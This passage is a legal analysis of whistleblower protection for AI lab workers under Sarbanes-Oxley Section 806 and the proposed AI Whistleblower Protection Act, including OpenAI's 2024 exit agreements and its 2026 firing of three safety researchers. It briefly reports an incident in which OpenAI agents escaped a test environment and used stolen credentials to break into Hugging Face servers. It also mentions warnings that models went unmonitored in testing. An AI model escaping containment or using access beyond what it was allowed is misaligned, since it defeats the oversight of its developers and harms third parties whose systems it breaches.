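OpenAI is still private. In June 2026 it announced a confidential IPO filing but added that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later pushed the likely date to 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

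Confidentially submitting a draft registration statement does not bring a company under Section 806. A private company may have to register its shares under section 12 of the Securities Exchange Act if enough people hold them, but unless OpenAI has done so, its employees can't rely on OpenAI's own status for coverage. They can still report securities violations to the SEC and claim protection under Dodd-Frank, which also applies to private employers.

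A stock market listing also gives employees more to report. SEC rules require a listed lab to publish regular reports on its business and risks. If an engineer reasonably believes that one of these reports misleads shareholders about a model, Section 806 protects her from retaliation for telling her manager.

### Private labs as contractors

*Lawson* may give employees of private labs another route to protection under Section 806 if their lab supplies a listed company, though this is an inference from the opinions and the Supreme Court did not decide it. OpenAI, for example, has supplied models to Microsoft for years. A long agreement to build a lab's models into a listed company's products looks like the lasting relationship that Lawson's lawyers had in mind. A listed company that buys a standard subscription on the lab's website is more like the customer buying rubber bands.

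Even if the lab is a contractor, the employee's protection would depend on what she reported and which limit the judge accepted. The table applies three readings of the law to four possible reports.

| What the lab's employee reports | Scalia's reading | The government's limit | *Gibney* and *Anthony* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lab is helping a listed customer mislead shareholders about the product it supplies | Protected | Protected | Protected |
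| The lab gave the customer fraudulent safety-test results to keep the contract | Protected | Probably protected | Not protected |
| The lab defrauded its own private investors | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| The lab's model is dangerous, but there is no fraud or breach of SEC rules | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

The fake test results are the most troubling case. A listed company that sells a private lab's model may depend on the lab's own testing, and the lab's employees may be the only people who know the results are false. Yet an employee who reported this to her manager could lose under *Gibney* because the listed company was the victim. She would have to decide whether to speak without knowing which reading a judge would choose.

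### Evaluators and data contractors

Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, and data contractors supply people who write and grade training examples. Most of these organizations are not listed companies, so their employees' protection depends on whether the client is listed. By going public, Anthropic probably extended Section 806 to the staff of firms that regularly work for it. The statute names subcontractors too, so it may protect employees of a small firm hired by a larger data contractor.

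An evaluator's employee could have a strong claim even under the narrow decisions. If she objected that her employer had softened its findings so that a publicly traded lab could reassure investors, her position would be close to that of the Andersen partner who questioned Enron's accounting. But an evaluator that tests a model unpaid, or without an agreement with the lab, may not be a contractor.

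Data workers face more obstacles. A worker who reports that her employer charged Meta for labeling that nobody did would have a case much like Gibney's, which he lost. Other data workers are freelancers, while the workers in *Lawson* were plainly employees of the contractor. Labor Department rules may help some freelancers because they define "employee" to include people whose employment a covered company could affect, but the Court didn't rely on that definition.

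Section 806 also protects employees' jobs but not their employers' contracts. If a listed lab stops hiring an outside evaluator because of what the evaluator's staff reported, the evaluator loses income, but there may be no employee who can bring a claim. The lab could instead complain to the evaluator about one employee, as Enron executives did about the UBS PaineWebber adviser. According to a newspaper report that Ginsburg cited, the firm fired him within hours. Under *Lawson*, an evaluator that fired an employee under such pressure could be liable to her if her report met the law's other conditions.

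## AI labs: the OpenAI dismissals and the bill before Congress

Two disputes at OpenAI did much to create demand for a law protecting whistleblowers at AI labs. The first, in 2024, was about contracts that kept former employees quiet. The second began in autumn 2026, when the company fired three safety researchers. OpenAI is still private, so Section 806 probably protected nobody in either dispute.

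### The 2024 exit agreements

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as AI approached human-level ability. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he would have had to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company to be sure of keeping nearly $2 million in vested equity. He refused to sign. The blog post *OpenAI Exodus* put the equity at 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

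That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The letter, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, asked companies for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organization. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained, correctly, that the signers offered few details, but people bound by confidentiality agreements have an obvious reason to be vague.

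In July, OpenAI whistleblowers told the SEC they had filed a complaint calling the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). SEC Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding reports of possible securities violations to the agency. Senator Grassley then wrote to Altman about the agreements.

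Section 806 protects employees who report violations of SEC rules. If OpenAI had been a covered company, an employee who told her manager that the agreements broke Rule 21F-17 could have claimed protection. But OpenAI put Kokotajlo's equity at risk because he would not sign a contract, and refusing to sign is not a report. Section 806 voids agreements that waive an employee's rights under it, but it does not generally stop a company from paying people to stay silent.

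### The 2026 dismissals

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

On October 1, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI wrote on X that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not say what the three had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

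The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter on October 8. They said the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni had been working on a commitment among AI companies to keep models' reasoning comprehensible to people. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".
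- Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's e-mail, which an OpenAI IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes.

Balesni's quotation and Wang's account come from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary Koch wrote with two co-authors. Koch runs a group that supports AI whistleblowers, so the article openly sides with the researchers.

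Later reports gave more of OpenAI's side. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), the company had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research. OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which also reported the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

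On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar called the three fired employees "apparent whistleblowers" and asked Altman what the employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They noted in their letter that OpenAI had itself referred Congress to METR's and Redwood's assessments of the Hugging Face incident. The company therefore welcomed some outside scrutiny, but the referral does not show that it had authorized the Signal chats.

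None of the three appears to have announced a lawsuit or a retaliation complaint. Any of them may have filed a complaint already or may still do so, because a complaint to the Labor Department can stay out of the news, and an employee fired at the start of October would have until about the end of March 2027 to file one under Section 806.

### The dismissals under Section 806

If OpenAI had been a covered company when it fired the researchers, their first difficulty would have been what they reported. The public accounts do not describe a report of fraud or of a broken SEC rule. Balesni was working on a safety commitment, Korbak was helping with an inquiry into a security failure, and Wang reported her own access to an e-mail. Even the break-in at Hugging Face would not qualify by itself, because computer hacking is not one of the six violations listed in Section 806.

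Their second difficulty would be whom they told. METR is neither a federal agency nor part of Congress. Korbak could argue that METR was a "person working for the employer" with authority to investigate misconduct, since OpenAI had asked it to investigate. OpenAI could answer that METR was independent and was examining what the agents did, not whether anyone had broken the law. The argument is much weaker for Greenblatt, unless OpenAI had given Redwood a similar role. The open letter went to OpenAI's safety committees, but only after the firings, so it cannot have caused them.

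If one of the researchers had also made a report that clearly qualified, OpenAI would probably rely on the same-decision defense, arguing that it would have fired that person anyway. It would help OpenAI to have a written policy from before the dispute, records of what the researcher sent, and examples of employees who had raised no concerns but were fired for the same breach. OpenAI has not published such evidence. The disappearing messages could hurt the researchers because they look like concealment. They could also hurt OpenAI, which would have the heavier burden of proof, if they erased the evidence of what anyone shared. The defense would look weakest against Wang if her account is accurate.

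If a court accepted METR as a permitted recipient, OpenAI's stated reason for firing Korbak would, unusually, be close to an admission that protected activity contributed to the decision. The company would have to show that it objected to something separate from the report, such as his disclosure of secrets that METR did not need.

According to Casar's letter, which cites *The New York Times*, two other OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Section 806 would not protect this warning even at a listed company, because the warning was about danger rather than deception of investors. A report that the company had misled its investors about safety would have the strongest claim to protection.

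But if the company had told shareholders in its annual report that it monitored every model during testing, and the employees had added that this was false, they would have been reporting possible securities fraud. They would have needed a reasonable belief that the statement was misleading about something that matters to investors, but not proof that anyone meant to deceive. The statement would also have had to be fairly specific, such as a claim about monitoring or test results, because one like "we take safety seriously" is usually too vague to be false.

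Under Section 806, an engineer who reports a danger is better protected if she has read her employer's securities filings and mentions them in her report. That makes some sense in a law about fraud, but it is a strange way to decide whom to protect for warning about a dangerous model.

### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would change

Grassley introduced the bill on May 15, 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, according to the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). "Today, too many people working in AI feel they’re unable to speak up," he said in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. The table compares the bill's text with the current Section 806.

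| | Section 806 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employers | Public companies, subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts, and their contractors, subcontractors and agents | Anyone engaged in commerce who pays the worker, including private companies |
| Workers | Employees, including contractors' own employees | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Subjects | Mail, wire, bank and securities fraud; SEC rules; federal laws on shareholder fraud | Violations of federal law connected with AI; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
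| Recipients | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors, and others working for the employer who can investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, and others working for the employer who the worker reasonably believes can investigate or act |
| Procedure | Labor Department complaint within 180 days; 180-day exit to court; jury trial | Labor Department complaint, apparently within 90 days; 180-day exit to court; jury trial |
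| Remedies | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, special damages including legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensatory damages including legal fees, other appropriate remedies |
| Waivers | Void, including advance agreements to arbitrate | Void, including agreements to arbitrate before seeking relief |

The bill would restore double back pay, which an amendment by its own sponsor removed in 2002. Its deadline for filing a complaint with the Labor Department is shorter than Section 806's current one, perhaps by accident. The bill sets no deadline of its own for the complaint but adopts the procedures of the airline whistleblower law, which allows 90 days, as Section 806 did until 2010. The bill's limits of three and six years apply to the later lawsuit, which a worker who missed the first deadline might never be able to file.

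The original version of the proposal defines a "covered individual" to include current and former independent contractors, so it would protect many freelance data workers whose position under Section 806 is doubtful. Sayidali and colleagues credit a later version with extending protection to contractors, which wrongly implies that the original left them out.

The bill would stop an outside evaluator from firing an employee for telling a regulator about a lab. But because the lab does not pay that employee, the bill would not stop it from retaliating against her, for example by cutting off her access to its models.

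#### Substantial and specific danger

This standard comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects federal employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court applied it to a police chief who had told a newspaper that staff shortages were putting the public at risk. The court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A danger that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions does not qualify.

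An engineer would have a good claim if she reported that an agent in current tests had obtained working passwords to outside servers and that nobody was monitoring it. Her claim would be weaker if she warned that her company's research might produce an uncontrollable system in ten years, although the right-to-warn letter was partly about such risks.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI developers, sets a higher threshold than the federal bill for warnings about danger. It protects them only if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk, which Sayidali and colleagues summarize as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53. Both protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety engineer who reasonably believed that a model could seriously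 injure 20 people might therefore be protected under the federal bill but not under SB 53's danger provision.

Under the federal bill, a worker must report a "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger, rather than the danger itself. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete these words. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, written for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and a policy research group called CARMA, they argue that workers would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, while employers could point to any response, however cosmetic.

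That somewhat overstates the burden, because a reasonable belief about each would be enough. The wording is a bigger problem for the first person who notices a danger. When she tells her manager, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so she may have no failure to report. The OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring might have had protection only after executives disregarded their warnings. Deleting the phrase would fix this.

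#### The three researchers under the bill

The bill would remove one of the two main obstacles for Korbak, Balesni and Wang. It would cover OpenAI while the company is private, and a concern about monitoring could count as a concern about a substantial and specific danger. But the bill's list of recipients closely follows Section 806 and includes no outside evaluators or safety groups. Korbak's argument about METR would be a little stronger, because protection under the bill depends on what the worker reasonably believed about the recipient's authority. The chats with Greenblatt would still be hard to bring under the bill.

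AIWI's amendments would protect evaluators' staff, and would protect public disclosure if other channels had failed or the danger was imminent. But they would not protect a lab employee who took a concern to an evaluator in ordinary circumstances, even if her employer had invited the evaluator in.

### A template and a warning

AIWI's researchers use Sarbanes-Oxley as both a template and a warning. They cite *Lawson*, and Congress's decision in 2010 to cover subsidiaries, as precedents for protecting evaluators. The warning comes from a complaint that Leahy and Grassley made that year about the Labor Department, which had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Section 806 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Sayidali and colleagues add that financial whistleblower laws have tended to follow disasters, and urge Congress not to wait for one in AI.

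Several of the proposed amendments address weaknesses already seen in Section 806. One would create a rebuttable presumption of retaliation if an employer punished a worker within 90 days of her report. This would help workers use timing to prove retaliation, an issue on which Murray's lawyers thought the Second Circuit had been too strict.

Another change would name equity in the back-pay provision. According to Gitau and colleagues, median pay for Anthropic engineers is about $557,000 a year in self-reported data, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. For an engineer who earns the median and gets half her pay in equity, two years of doubled back pay would come to about $1.1 million if a court counted only cash, and $2.2 million if it also counted equity. Naming equity would settle whether it counts, but Congress would still have to specify when to value it.

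A third amendment copies Rule 21F-17 and would forbid employers from discouraging protected reports, including through confidentiality agreements. The bill already makes such agreements unenforceable against a protected report, but an employee who does not know this may stay silent anyway. Given the 2024 dispute, this amendment may best fit how AI labs have tried to keep people quiet.

The proposed penalties are more ambitious. A company could owe up to 1 percent of its worldwide revenue for each violation ($50 million for a lab with $5 billion in revenue), and managers who deliberately retaliated could go to prison. Another section of Sarbanes-Oxley, which is not limited to public companies, already makes some retaliation a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. But it protects only people who give a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offense.

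The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of government penalties, but neither the bill nor AIWI's main amendments would do so. The bill also creates no anonymous reporting channel, and its procedure requires the government to notify the employer when a worker files a retaliation complaint.

Employers have reasonable grounds for concern too. Labs hold designs that rivals and foreign governments would like to steal, and the bill treats the theft of advanced AI as a danger worth reporting. Yet it has no rules about how much technical detail a worker may hand over or how an agency must protect it. Section 806 refers to "Federal" agencies, while the bill says only "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", which could include state agencies and perhaps foreign ones. The bill does protect only "lawful" acts, so it would not excuse selling model designs to a competitor. Secure reporting channels would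 address this concern better than a narrower list of protected subjects.

The objection about vagueness is also partly right. The bill covers any violation of federal law "committed during" the use of AI, and it defines AI broadly, excluding only common products such as word processors. If a company schedules shifts with machine learning, the bill, read literally, could protect a warehouse worker there who reports unpaid overtime. That may be good for the worker, but it has little to do with AI safety and gives businesses outside the AI industry a reason to oppose the bill. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" is fairly clear by comparison, because courts have interpreted it for decades.

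### Where the proposals stand

Labor, consumer and anti-fraud groups have endorsed the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office. The Senate sent the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the day Grassley introduced it, and the bill-tracking page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on wtfvote.us lists no action since.

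In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also filed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defense bill as something it must pass. But the Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists at least 90 amendments to the same bill, each "ordered to lie on the table", which means that nothing happens to it unless a senator calls it up.

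The Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan draft bill on AI, has its own whistleblower section. Sayidali and colleagues praised it more cautiously in August and still thought Grassley's bill was the strongest. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any of these proposals not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.
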